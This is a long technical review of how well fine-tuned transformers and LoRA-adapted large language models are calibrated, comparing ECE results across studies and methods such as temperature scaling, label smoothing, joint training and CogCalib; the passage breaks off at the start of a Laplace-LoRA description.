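In-domain, the pretrained models had an ECE between 1.8% and 2.7%. RoBERTa had a lower ECE than BERT on all three tasks, which Desai and Durrett attribute to its more thorough pretraining. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because they fine-tuned BERT without weight decay and with twice the learning rate.

On SNLI, however, the smallest model, DA, had the lowest ECE, 1.5 points below BERT's. This difference is probably real, because the test set has 4,923 examples, which gives accuracy a standard error of about half a point. DA has fewer parameters than SNLI has training examples (549,368), so it probably could not fit every label, which would keep its confidence down. It was also about 5 points less accurate than BERT.

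Fine-tuned transformers also had low ECE in a second experiment. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same data with slightly different settings. Its ECE was 2.21% on SNLI, 2.44% on QQP and 1.38% on SWAG.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, doubt that a low in-domain ECE shows good calibration, arguing that it can come from high accuracy combined with high confidence on every input. That can't be the main explanation for BERT's low ECE here. If BERT had been nearly certain of every answer, its ECE would have been close to its error rate, which was 10% on SNLI and 21% on SWAG. Its ECE was about 2.5% on both, so it must have been considerably less confident on some inputs.

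Temperature scaling reduced the in-domain ECE of both models to between 0.8% and 1.1%. Desai and Durrett chose the temperature that gave the lowest calibration error on held-out data, whereas Guo and colleagues minimised NLL. The fitted values ranged from 0.99 to 1.39, so the models were at most mildly overconfident. BERT's temperature of 1.20 on SNLI would lower a two-class confidence of 95% to 92%. Its temperature on SWAG was 0.99, which hardly changes any probability, yet its ECE fell from 2.49% to 0.85%. The five runs may have needed temperatures above and below 1 that averaged out.

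Label smoothing with α = 0.1 raised in-domain ECE to between 6% and 10%, because smoothing makes a nearly calibrated model underconfident. Temperature scaling should have corrected this, but it raised ECE by a further 0.9 to 2.6 points in all six cases. A temperature fitted to the smoothed model should not have done this much harm, because the search included a temperature of 1, which leaves the model unchanged. The result therefore isn't good evidence that smoothed models are hard to rescale.

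### Higher calibration error on small datasets

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about BERT. They trained it and a small convolutional network on the first 15 categories of 20 Newsgroups. BERT was more accurate than the convolutional network (87.4% against 83.9%), but its ECE was also higher (9.5% against 4.0%).

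They then fine-tuned BERT on five more datasets, all with far less training data than SNLI. These were the full 20 Newsgroups, Web of Science (scientific articles from 134 fields), Yahoo (questions on ten topics), and versions of the last two with fewer classes. BERT's ECE, averaged over five runs, ranged from 6.7% to 11.6% across these datasets.

Temperature scaling removed 30% to 60% of this error, leaving an ECE of 3.6% to 8.2%. After scaling, BERT's calibration error was still several times higher than in Desai and Durrett's experiments, so a common scale factor accounts for only part of the miscalibration.

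Kong and colleagues attribute overconfidence to fine-tuning a very large model on limited labelled data, which lets the model overfit the training likelihood. They propose training on two kinds of artificial example. The first lies between two real examples and has a label that mixes their classes. The second is so distorted that it no longer resembles the training data, and the loss penalises confident answers to it. Using both kinds reduced ECE to between 3.0% and 4.4% with almost no change in accuracy. On the 15-category task, the mixed examples alone could lower ECE from 9.2% to 2.8%, which agrees with other evidence that softer targets lower confidence.

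In experiments by Guo, Mukhoti, Wang and their colleagues, networks without pretraining had an ECE of 8% to 21% on 20 Newsgroups, a range that includes BERT's 11.6%. Part of the difference between the two BERT papers therefore probably comes from the datasets and how long the models trained on them, whatever the effect of pretraining.

### Which differences between the studies matter

Both papers used the base version of BERT, so the number of parameters can't explain why they disagree. The table compares their other conditions. Desai and Durrett used the first three datasets, and Kong and colleagues used the last three. The last column gives ECE as a share of the error rate, which is the highest ECE an overconfident model can have.

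| Dataset | Classes | Training examples per class | Maximum epochs | BERT's accuracy | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | about 183,000 | 3 | 90.0% | 2.5% | 26% |
| QQP | 2 | about 182,000 | 3 | 90.3% | 2.7% | 28% |
| SWAG | 4 options | 73,547 questions in all | 3 | 79.4% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | about 450 | 10 | 84.6% | 11.6% | 75% |
| Web of Science | 134 | about 170 | 10 | 79.4% | 6.7% | 33% |
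| Yahoo | 10 | 2,000 | 5 | 71.9% | 10.5% | 37% |

Accuracy doesn't explain why the studies' calibration results differ. BERT was equally accurate on SWAG and Web of Science, but its ECE was 2.5% on SWAG and 6.7% on Web of Science.

The clearest difference between SNLI and 20 Newsgroups is how many times the model trained on each example. On SNLI, it made at most three passes over more than half a million examples. Every example is new during the first pass, which favours calibrated probabilities. On 20 Newsgroups, it made up to ten passes over about 9,000 articles, so it could probably learn their labels early and spend the remaining epochs enlarging its logits. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on test articles was about 96%, against an accuracy of 85%.

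The number of examples per class doesn't predict ECE on its own. Web of Science has the fewest, but its ECE was lower than that of 20 Newsgroups and Yahoo, possibly because ten epochs weren't enough for BERT to fit all 134 classes. According to Berta and colleagues, overconfidence is largely the gap between training and test accuracy, but neither paper reports training accuracy.

The number of classes also seems to matter little by itself. Kong and colleagues compared each of their three collections with a version that had fewer classes but almost the same number of examples per class. ECE rose from 9.2% to 11.6% when they went from 15 to 20 newsgroups, stayed at about 6.7% from 100 to 134 scientific fields, and rose from 10.1% to 10.5% from 8 to 10 Yahoo topics. In all three, ECE as a share of the error rate changed by 5 points or less. These are small increases in the number of classes,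 though, and the comparison doesn't cover a change from two or three classes to 20.

Neither paper varied training length or dataset size within one task. Chen and colleagues varied both, along with the number of trainable parameters, model size and whether the model was pretrained. They tested RoBERTa and T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder transformer, on film reviews, MNLI, news topics and Yahoo questions. They trained each model to fill in the blank in a template with a word that stood for the answer.

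In these experiments, models became more confident as they fitted their training data more closely. Chen and colleagues describe a first phase in which accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the second phase, accuracy stays about the same while confidence keeps rising, so ECE increases. This second phase was clearest when they trained for longer or made more parameters trainable. The pattern within a single fine-tuning run is the same as in image networks trained from scratch.

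Adding training examples had a less regular effect. They varied the number from none to 1,024 per class, and up to 8,192 on MNLI, and averaged five runs at each size. ECE changed sharply at some sizes, in the direction expected from how fast accuracy grew relative to confidence. Their experiments therefore support training length more strongly than the number of examples per class as the explanation.

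A large dataset doesn't guarantee a low ECE. T5 fine-tuned on MNLI, which has 392,702 training examples, was 86.5% accurate with a mean confidence of 94.9%. Its ECE was 8.35%, which equals the difference between the two after rounding, so it was overconfident at essentially every confidence level and the choice of bins made no difference. Chen and colleagues trained on MNLI for up to 225,000 steps, whereas Desai and Durrett's longest run, BERT on SNLI, had at most about 103,000. Longer training may explain the higher ECE, but the model and the task also differed.

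Larger models were not consistently better or worse calibrated. When Chen and colleagues scaled T5 up to 3 billion parameters, ECE rose on tasks where accuracy had stopped improving, such as Yahoo. They contrast this with an earlier finding that larger language models are better calibrated, which came from a benchmark hard enough that accuracy kept rising with size. According to *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), Dan and Roth found in 2021 that smaller pretrained transformers gave more reliable predictions. These results are consistent with the idea that ECE depends on how much a larger model's accuracy rises relative to its confidence.

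One could test the disagreement directly by fine-tuning BERT on subsets of SNLI of different sizes, for three epochs and for ten, and recording training accuracy and ECE. None of these studies did this, and they used only models from 2020 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for newer encoders. Boulila and colleagues fine-tuned 12 text encoders for their 2026 study, but they found underconfidence in an average of three rescaled models, which doesn't show whether a single encoder is overconfident.

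### Confidence in wrong answers

Besides ECE, Chen and colleagues measured a model's average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. On MNLI, T5 was 96.5% confident on average when it was right and 84.1% confident when it was wrong. Confidence in wrong answers rose throughout training, even early on, when ECE could fall. Larger models and pretrained models were also more confident in their mistakes. Chen and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models do not learn to become calibrated in training.

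A calibrated classifier can be equally confident in all its answers, so high confidence in wrong answers is not by itself a sign of miscalibration. Confidence in wrong answers mostly reflects discrimination, which is how well the classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The rise of ECE late in training is better evidence of worsening calibration.

Temperature scaling reduced T5's ECE on MNLI from 8.35% to 2.75%, but the model's average confidence was still 74.2% when it was wrong, compared with 91.6% when it was right. If a developer used its probabilities as soft labels, the examples it misclassified would have about three-quarters of their probability on a wrong class, on average.

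Chen and colleagues also trained a second T5 on held-out data to predict whether the first model's answer was right, and used that prediction as the confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers on MNLI fell to 45.8%, while confidence in right answers fell only to 84.7%. The method therefore separates wrong answers from right ones much better than temperature scaling does. But ECE rose to 12.2%, because the mean confidence of 79.4% was below the accuracy of 86.5%. Further rescaling might correct that, though they didn't test it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also limited by its need for a large labelled set, which the developer could otherwise have used for fine-tuning.

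### Out-of-domain data

Fine-tuned transformers are much worse calibrated out-of-domain than in-domain. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, BERT and RoBERTa had an ECE between 3.6% and 12.6% on the three out-of-domain datasets. Both were far better calibrated than the smaller networks on HellaSWAG, but on the tweets all four models had an ECE between 8.4% and 9.8%, and ESIM's was the lowest.

The models failed differently on HellaSWAG and the tweets. On HellaSWAG, BERT's accuracy dropped by 45 points. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence fell from about 82% to 47%, a large drop but still too small. On the tweets, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 4 points, but on the same assumption its mean confidence rose from 93% to 96%, so it was more confident on unfamiliar text than on the kind of text it had trained on.

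The figures also depend on which out-of-domain examples are in the test set. Desai and Durrett split each evaluation set into development and test halves. On HellaSWAG, BERT's ECE was 2.2% on the development half and 12.6% on the test half, and RoBERTa's accuracy was 59.0% and 41.7%, respectively. A single out-of-domain ECE is therefore a rough guide to calibration on a developer's own data. Chen and colleagues add that calibration can be better out-of-domain than in-domain if the in-domain dataset is harder.

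Fine-tuned models can be far more confident than accurate on test sets designed to defeat them. T5 fine-tuned on MNLI was 92.4% confident but only 55.1% accurate on HANS, a set of inference problems on which common shortcuts fail. On ANLI, whose problems people wrote to mislead language models, it was 85.6% confident and 31.3% accurate, slightly worse than random guessing among three classes.

Desai and Durrett tested whether temperature scaling or label smoothing helps out-of-domain. They fitted the temperature on in-domain data only. The table gives ECE.

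| Model | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one-hot labels | 7.03% | 8.51% | 12.62% |
| BERT, one-hot labels, rescaled | 3.61% | 7.15% | 12.83% |
| BERT, smoothed labels | 3.74% | 6.30% | 5.73% |
| RoBERTa, one-hot labels | 3.62% | 9.55% | 11.93% |
| RoBERTa, one-hot labels, rescaled | 1.46% | 7.86% | 11.22% |
| RoBERTa, smoothed labels | 4.50% | 8.91% | 2.14% |

Temperature scaling on in-domain data halved the ECE on MNLI but did little on the tweets and HellaSWAG. The best temperatures for those two datasets were about 2.8 to 3.6, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 in-domain, so temperatures chosen on in-domain data were too low for them.

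Without rescaling, smoothed labels gave a lower out-of-domain ECE than one-hot labels in five of the six cases, with the largest difference on HellaSWAG. Smoothing had raised the in-domain ECE, so it probably helped out of domain by lowering confidence on all inputs, as in Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments with image models. The developer has to choose whether to calibrate the model for in-domain or out-of-domain data.

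### Pretrained features that fine-tuning erases

To find the cause of the out-of-domain overconfidence, He and colleagues examined how fine-tuning changes the pretrained model. They first measured RoBERTa's calibration before fine-tuning, on the masked-word task it was pretrained for. Across seven text collections, its ECE was 2.7% to 7.5% with 15% of the words masked and 4.3% to 10.1% with half masked.

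They then fine-tuned the model on QQP and tracked its confidence on the Quora questions, the tweets, and Wikipedia text, where judging whether two texts mean the same has no right answer. Confidence rose on all three during training. It was highest on the Wikipedia text throughout and reached nearly 100% there after three epochs. Fine-tuning also made texts from different sources much harder to tell apart by the model's features. They conclude that fine-tuning for classification erases features the model needs to recognise unfamiliar text, a case of catastrophic forgetting.

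Kong and colleagues had seen something similar. They trained BERT on 15 newsgroup categories and tested it on articles from the other five, so every prediction it could make was wrong. It made many of these predictions with high confidence.

To test the idea, He and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods that keep the model close to its pretrained state. One method decays the weights towards their pretrained values. Another, Mixout, randomly resets a share of the weights to those values at each step. A third, joint training, has the model continue to fill in masked words while it learns the classification task, using either the task's own texts or Wikipedia text from its pretraining. They also tested adapters, which mostly lowered ECE but raised it on SWAG. The table gives RoBERTa's ECE, averaged over five runs.

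| Method | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.21% | 2.44% | 1.38% | 4.06% | 10.09% | 8.80% |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 1.71% | 1.25% | 1.29% | 0.87% | 8.01% | 8.21% |
| Mixout | 1.70% | 1.17% | 0.78% | 1.14% | 5.75% | 7.52% |
| Joint training, task texts | 0.67% | 0.57% | 0.91% | 1.26% | 6.49% | 7.64% |
| Joint training, pretraining texts | 1.09% | 0.91% | 1.94% | 1.20% | 1.27% | 5.23% |

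All four methods lowered ECE on all three out-of-domain datasets. In-domain, ECE rose only on SWAG, with joint training on pretraining texts. Decay towards the pretrained weights worked, as the argument about weight decay suggested, but it needed a strong penalty and lowered accuracy by about one point on SNLI and QQP. Joint training on the pretraining texts almost removed the overconfidence on the tweets. Giving the masked-word task more weight kept the model's features closer to the pretrained ones and lowered ECE, until the weight was so large that classification got worse.

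The evidence that forgetting causes the overconfidence is suggestive but not conclusive. These methods also make it harder for the model to fit its training labels, which would lower confidence even if forgetting had no effect. The joint-training models had a penalty on the length of the feature vectors, which He and colleagues say acts much like temperature scaling. They also chose the settings for joint training using out-of-domain as well as in-domain validation data, an advantage the ordinary fine-tuned models did not have.

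Forgetting explains the in-domain results less well. RoBERTa's ECE was 4.2% when predicting masked words in the Quora questions before fine-tuning, and 2.4% when classifying those questions afterwards. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but there is no sign in these figures that fine-tuning on a large dataset worsened an initially calibrated model's calibration on familiar text.

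## Large language models fine-tuned as classifiers with low-rank adapters

RoBERTa has at most a few hundred million parameters, so developers can retrain all of them. Large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, have billions. To turn one into a classifier, developers usually freeze its parameters and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) with less than 1% as many. These classifiers are often very overconfident, even though such a small adapter might seem unable to overfit.

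### The adapter and its size

An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix *W*₀ unchanged and adds a trainable product to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If *W*₀ is a *d* × *d* matrix, then *A* is *r* × *d* and *B* is *d* × *r*. The rank *r* is small, such as 8, and α is a fixed scaling constant. *A* reduces the layer's *d* inputs to *r* numbers, and *B* expands them into a correction to the layer's *d* outputs. Training usually starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the adapted model is at first identical to the pretrained one.

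A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and *d* = 4,096. A full *d* × *d* matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536. Each layer has three matrices, called query, key and value, that control how tokens draw information from one another. Adapting these three in every layer takes 96 adapters with 6.3 million parameters in total, or 0.09% of the model's parameter count.

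That is small compared with the model's parameter count but large compared with the number of examples in most fine-tuning datasets. With 2,000 training examples, the adapter has more than 3,000 parameters per example, and the label of a four-option question carries only two bits of information. The pretrained features may also separate the classes fairly well before fine-tuning. Even a new output layer without an adapter can often fit every label in a dataset this small.

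Once the model fits its training labels, further training inflates the logits, a change that requires few adjustable parameters. A single scale factor accounted for most of the miscalibration in Guo and colleagues' image networks, and an adapter's millions of parameters can produce a similar change.

### Reading label probabilities from a language model

Developers can get class probabilities from a language model in two ways. They can replace its output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a new layer that gives one logit per class. Or they can keep the output layer, phrase the task as a question, and read the logits of the answer tokens, such as "A" and "B" or "True" and "False".

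When a model classifies by predicting an answer token, its confidence depends on whether the softmax covers the whole vocabulary or only the answer tokens. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 45% and "B" 15%, and spreads the other 40% over tokens such as "The". Its confidence in A is 45% over the whole vocabulary, but 75% over the two answer tokens. Fine-tuning soon teaches the model to start with an answer token, which makes the two figures nearly equal, but comparisons with the model before fine-tuning can still be misleading.

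The choice of output layer also affects how large the logits can grow. If the developer leaves the pretrained output layer frozen, the normalization layer before it keeps the feature vector at a roughly constant length, so the adapter can widen the gap between two answers' logits only by rotating the vector towards one answer. This limits confidence, but the limit is high, since pretrained models are often almost certain of the next token.

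Another option is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "True" as the confidence. This probability is sensitive to the prompt's wording. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six instruction-tuned models assigned an answer 15.8 points more confidence on average when the prompt presented it as the model's own reply instead of the user's.

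### Calibration before fine-tuning

A base model is a language model that has had only pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of base models ranging from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. On mathematics problems, they became underconfident if they first reasoned step by step.

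Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base models are better calibrated than many image classifiers because of when training stops. Language model developers stop before the loss on held-out text rises, while image classifier developers often continue as long as the error rate falls, even if the held-out loss is rising. This is an interpretation, not an experimental result, but it agrees with the early-stopping experiments on image networks.

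Most developers, however, start from an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on example answers, and often reinforcement learning as well, to make it a useful assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They read confidence from the next-token probabilities of the answer letters A to D. They ran the instruction-tuned versions with and without the chat template, the fixed format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table gives ECE.

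| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points on average and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat template added another 2.7 points of ECE. Within each family, calibration worsened more in the smaller model than in the larger one. Gemma 3 (4B) with the template had an error rate of 41.9%, almost the same as its ECE, so its confidence must have been close to 100% on every answer.

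In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs on instructions paired with example answers. Calibration generally got worse with each epoch. Training on answers written by another language model harmed calibration more than training on the same number written by volunteers, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the volunteers' answers. During pretraining, longer training improved calibration or left it stable, except that calibration error on MMLU rose at the very end.

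Researchers disagree about which stage of instruction tuning causes miscalibration. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did no further harm to calibration after a model had been fine-tuned on example answers. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one fine-tuned on example answers was still fairly well calibrated. Significant miscalibration appeared only after a further stage that trained the model to prefer some answers over others, using a loss that isn't a proper scoring rule. The two findings may not conflict, because one study measured confidence by the probability of the next token and the other by the share of sampled answers.

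A developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model may therefore inherit overconfidence that her own fine-tuning did not cause.

### Training on facts the model already knows

A pretrained model can already give many of the answers in a fine-tuning dataset. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects calibration. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and put rank-8 adapters on all its linear layers. By the same arithmetic as before, that is about 21 million trainable parameters.

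The researchers first asked the model each question in OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on elementary science, using ten different prompts. They counted a question as known if the model's most likely answer was right for every prompt, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even in repeated random sampling. They left out the questions in between. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known, and fine-tuned a model on each.

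ECE rose with the share of known questions on OpenBookQA and two other question sets. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made calibration worse. Wang and colleagues found the same trend in Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and when they fine-tuned all of Llama3-8B's weights.

In the training curves, test accuracy for the model trained on known questions levelled off after about 200 steps, or 400 examples at the listed batch size of 2, but its confidence kept rising. It ended up more than 85% confident on average in its right answers and in its wrong ones. When the model was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. At step 600, AUROC was 0.77 with known questions and 0.85 with unknown ones, so training on known questions hurt discrimination as well as calibration.

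Wang and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the speed of learning. The model quickly learns the examples that match what it learned in pretraining, and further training on them only raises its confidence. The same happens in image networks that have fitted their labels, except that the language model already fits many of the labels before fine-tuning begins.

The selection of questions probably also contributes to the difference in ECE. Suppose a model is calibrated and right on 75% of all questions. It is right on every known question, so 100% is the calibrated confidence for that training set, and even unlimited training data of this kind would push the model towards it. Its preferred answer to every unknown question is wrong, so training on those questions takes probability away from the answers it prefers. Some of the difference would therefore appear without any overfitting,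 because neither set has the test set's mixture of easy and hard questions.

Wang and colleagues deleted known questions from ordinary datasets, which should help if those questions are harmful in themselves. The deletions consistently improved accuracy but not calibration. Deleting 25% of the known questions lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but raised it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single percentage suits every dataset.

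### A calibration loss on known examples only

Instead of deleting known examples, Wang and colleagues limit the model's confidence on them. Their method, CogCalib, adds a second term to the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\, I\, L_{\text{cal}}$$

Here *I* is 1 if the example counts as known and 0 otherwise, and β sets the strength of the term. The calibration loss *L*_cal can be label smoothing, a variant that penalises only logit gaps above a margin, or the penalty on confident predictions. Asking the model every question many times during training would take too long, so CogCalib treats an example as known if its NLL is below a threshold. It regularly resets the threshold to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones on a sample of the training data. So in practice, the calibration loss applies to examples that the model currently gets right.

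The table gives ECE for Llama3-8B with adapters on five datasets. The task in WinoGrande, used here in a small and a medium version, is to choose which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, smoothing known examples | ECE, confidence penalty on known examples |
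|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 78.0% | 20.5% | 15.4% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 16.5% | 12.3% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 7.7% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, ECE was 74% to 96% of the error rate, close to the highest value an overconfident model can have. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence was 96% to 99.6%. On the large datasets that Desai and Durrett used, BERT's ECE was only 12% to 28% of its error rate.

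Smoothing the labels of known examples cut the average ECE from 14.5% to 4.5% without reducing accuracy. It did best on BoolQ, where accuracy is highest, and worst on the small WinoGrande set, where accuracy is lowest. If the smoothed models were still overconfident throughout, their mean confidence was between 86% and 92% on all five datasets. A smoothing strength of 0.1 gives the right answer a target of about 90%, so the method seems to have capped confidence near that value regardless of accuracy.

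Results with the confidence penalty were more erratic. On ARC-Challenge, ECE was 15.7% at a penalty strength of 0.075, 7.2% at 0.1 and 15.9% at 0.125. The table shows only the results at 0.1.

Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE only to 11.4%, which is surprising because BoolQ and WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so a high enough temperature could bring mean confidence down to the accuracy on either task. The fitted temperatures were probably too low. Scarce data can't be the whole reason, because the small WinoGrande set had only 80 validation examples but BoolQ had 1,000. CogCalib's advantage over a well-fitted temperature is probably smaller than the gap in the table.

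Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied the extra loss to all examples, or to a random selection of the same size, instead of only to the known examples. Smoothing the known examples also improved out-of-domain calibration. For a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, it reduced ECE on MMLU's psychology questions from 23.4% to 14.8%. CogCalib adds no computation when the model is in use, unlike an ensemble or a Bayesian treatment such as Laplace-LoRA.

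### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

If training more parameters caused overconfidence, models fine-tuned with adapters should be better calibrated than fully fine-tuned ones. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) compared the two methods using RoBERTa on GLUE, a collection of short-text classification tasks, with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. The table gives the mean ECE and its standard deviation over training runs, with tasks ordered by size.

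| Task | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 10.4% ± 4.5 | 12.4% ± 0.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,700 | 11.1% ± 2.3 | 8.8% ± 1.2 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 8,500 | 13.6% ± 0.8 | 12.0% ± 2.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 3.5% ± 1.7 | 4.6% ± 0.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 105,000 | 7.2% ± 0.2 | 3.6% ± 1.1 |

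The difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on QNLI. Trojan and Gebala conclude that the effect depends on the task. The amount of training data may be the reason. The adapters have fewer than 800,000 parameters, which is fewer than eight per training example on QNLI but more than 100 on RTE. Adapters can limit confidence only if they can't easily fit all the labels, which is more likely on QNLI. SST-2 doesn't fit this explanation, because it is also large and adapters had no advantage there.

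Results also differ across other comparisons of low-rank adaptation with full fine-tuning. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) read probabilities from a new classification layer and found similar ECE for both methods, although the adapted models' probabilities clustered more at the extremes, a sign of overconfidence. In the classification experiments of *1LoRA* (2025), models with rank-1 adapters were very slightly better calibrated than fully fine-tuned ones.

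*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much better calibration with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. RoBERTa fine-tuned in full on SNLI had a mean confidence of 96% and an ECE of 1.8%, compared with 80% and 14.9% with rank-16 adapters. The adapted model was probably underconfident, because consistent overconfidence would imply an accuracy of only 65%, and RoBERTa normally reaches about 90% on SNLI. The result comes from a single training run, but it shows that an adapted model can also be underconfident because the adapter has too little capacity or training.

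Adapters have looked better for calibration in larger models. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions, the versions with adapters were better calibrated than the fully fine-tuned versions on all three of their tests. Over more epochs, ECE rose by only about 0.1 points with adapters, but it rose visibly with full fine-tuning. This is consistent with He and colleagues' view that overconfidence comes partly from overwriting pretrained features, because adapters change those features less.

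Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned all of Llama3-8B's weights on ARC-Challenge. ECE was 29.8%, compared with 16.5% for adapters, but accuracy was also much lower (66.8% compared with 81.4%). ECE was about 90% of the error rate in both cases. The fully fine-tuned model wasn't more confident, and its ECE was higher because it made more mistakes. The two runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of the adapter.

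### Rank, dataset size and training length

Adapter rank has had a fairly small effect on calibration where researchers varied it. On SNLI, raising the rank from 4 to 16 lowered ECE only from 15.2% to 14.9%. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a study of image classifiers, reports that a higher rank raises accuracy but harms calibration. On CIFAR-100, the calibration of a single adapted network began to deteriorate only at rank 32.

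Freezing *A* at its random starting values and training only *B* restricts an adapter more than a low rank alone does. Trojan and Gebala tested this in a variant of LoRA in which a small additional network generates the adapter matrices. When that network was a transformer, freezing *A* gave an ECE of 2.8% on SST-2, compared with 4.6% for ordinary adapters, but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. On CoLA, it lowered ECE from 12.0% to 10.0%, but performance fell by more than on SST-2. When the generating network was a simpler one, freezing *A* raised ECE on both tasks, from 3.7% to 4.7% on SST-2 and from 11.6% to 13.0% on CoLA. Training fewer parameters therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration.

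The two versions of WinoGrande come close to a controlled test of training-set size, because they have the same task and test sets of the same size. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) describes the small version as the most prone to overconfidence of its six benchmarks for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for four models with adapters.

| Model | Error rate, 580 examples | ECE, 580 examples | Error rate, 2,258 examples | ECE, 2,258 examples |
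|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 22.0% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Llama2-13B | 25.4% | 17.0% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 19.5% | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 21.3% | 16.9% | 15.5% |

Training on nearly four times as much data lowered ECE in every model, but ECE was still more than 90% of the error rate. The models made fewer errors, and their confidence in all their answers stayed close to 100%. ECE fell least for Llama2-13B because its confidence had been lower with the small set and rose along with its accuracy. More data reduced overconfidence only by reducing errors, at least up to 2,258 examples.

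The evidence on training length is more consistent. On CoLA and SST-2, longer training worsened ECE in every configuration that Trojan and Gebala tried, even when the task score was still improving. Image networks show the same conflict between accuracy and calibration, but here it appeared with far fewer trainable parameters.

Discrimination can also change quickly from one epoch to the next. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned language models for ten epochs and measured how well their confidence distinguished wrong answers from correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The score fell by as much as 0.29 in a single epoch. The most useful measure of confidence also changed with the number of epochs, so a developer who picks a measure after a short trial run may need a different one for the final model.

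## Bayesian and ensemble treatments of low-rank adapters

When a low-rank adapter is trained on a few thousand questions, many settings of its weights would fit the labels about equally well, and ordinary fine-tuning keeps just one. If the others would answer a new question differently, the model's prediction will be more confident than the data justify. On this explanation, fine-tuned models are overconfident because fine-tuning does not account for uncertainty about the weights, and averaging predictions over many plausible adapters should correct the overconfidence.

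Uncertainty about the weights and logits that are all too large are different explanations for overconfidence. If uncertainty about the weights is the cause, a correction should lower confidence most on the questions where plausible adapters disagree, whereas temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number.

### Laplace-LoRA step by step

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, proposed Laplace-LoRA, which leaves training unchanged and estimates the uncertainty afterwards.

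1. The developer trains the adapter as usual and stores the final weights.
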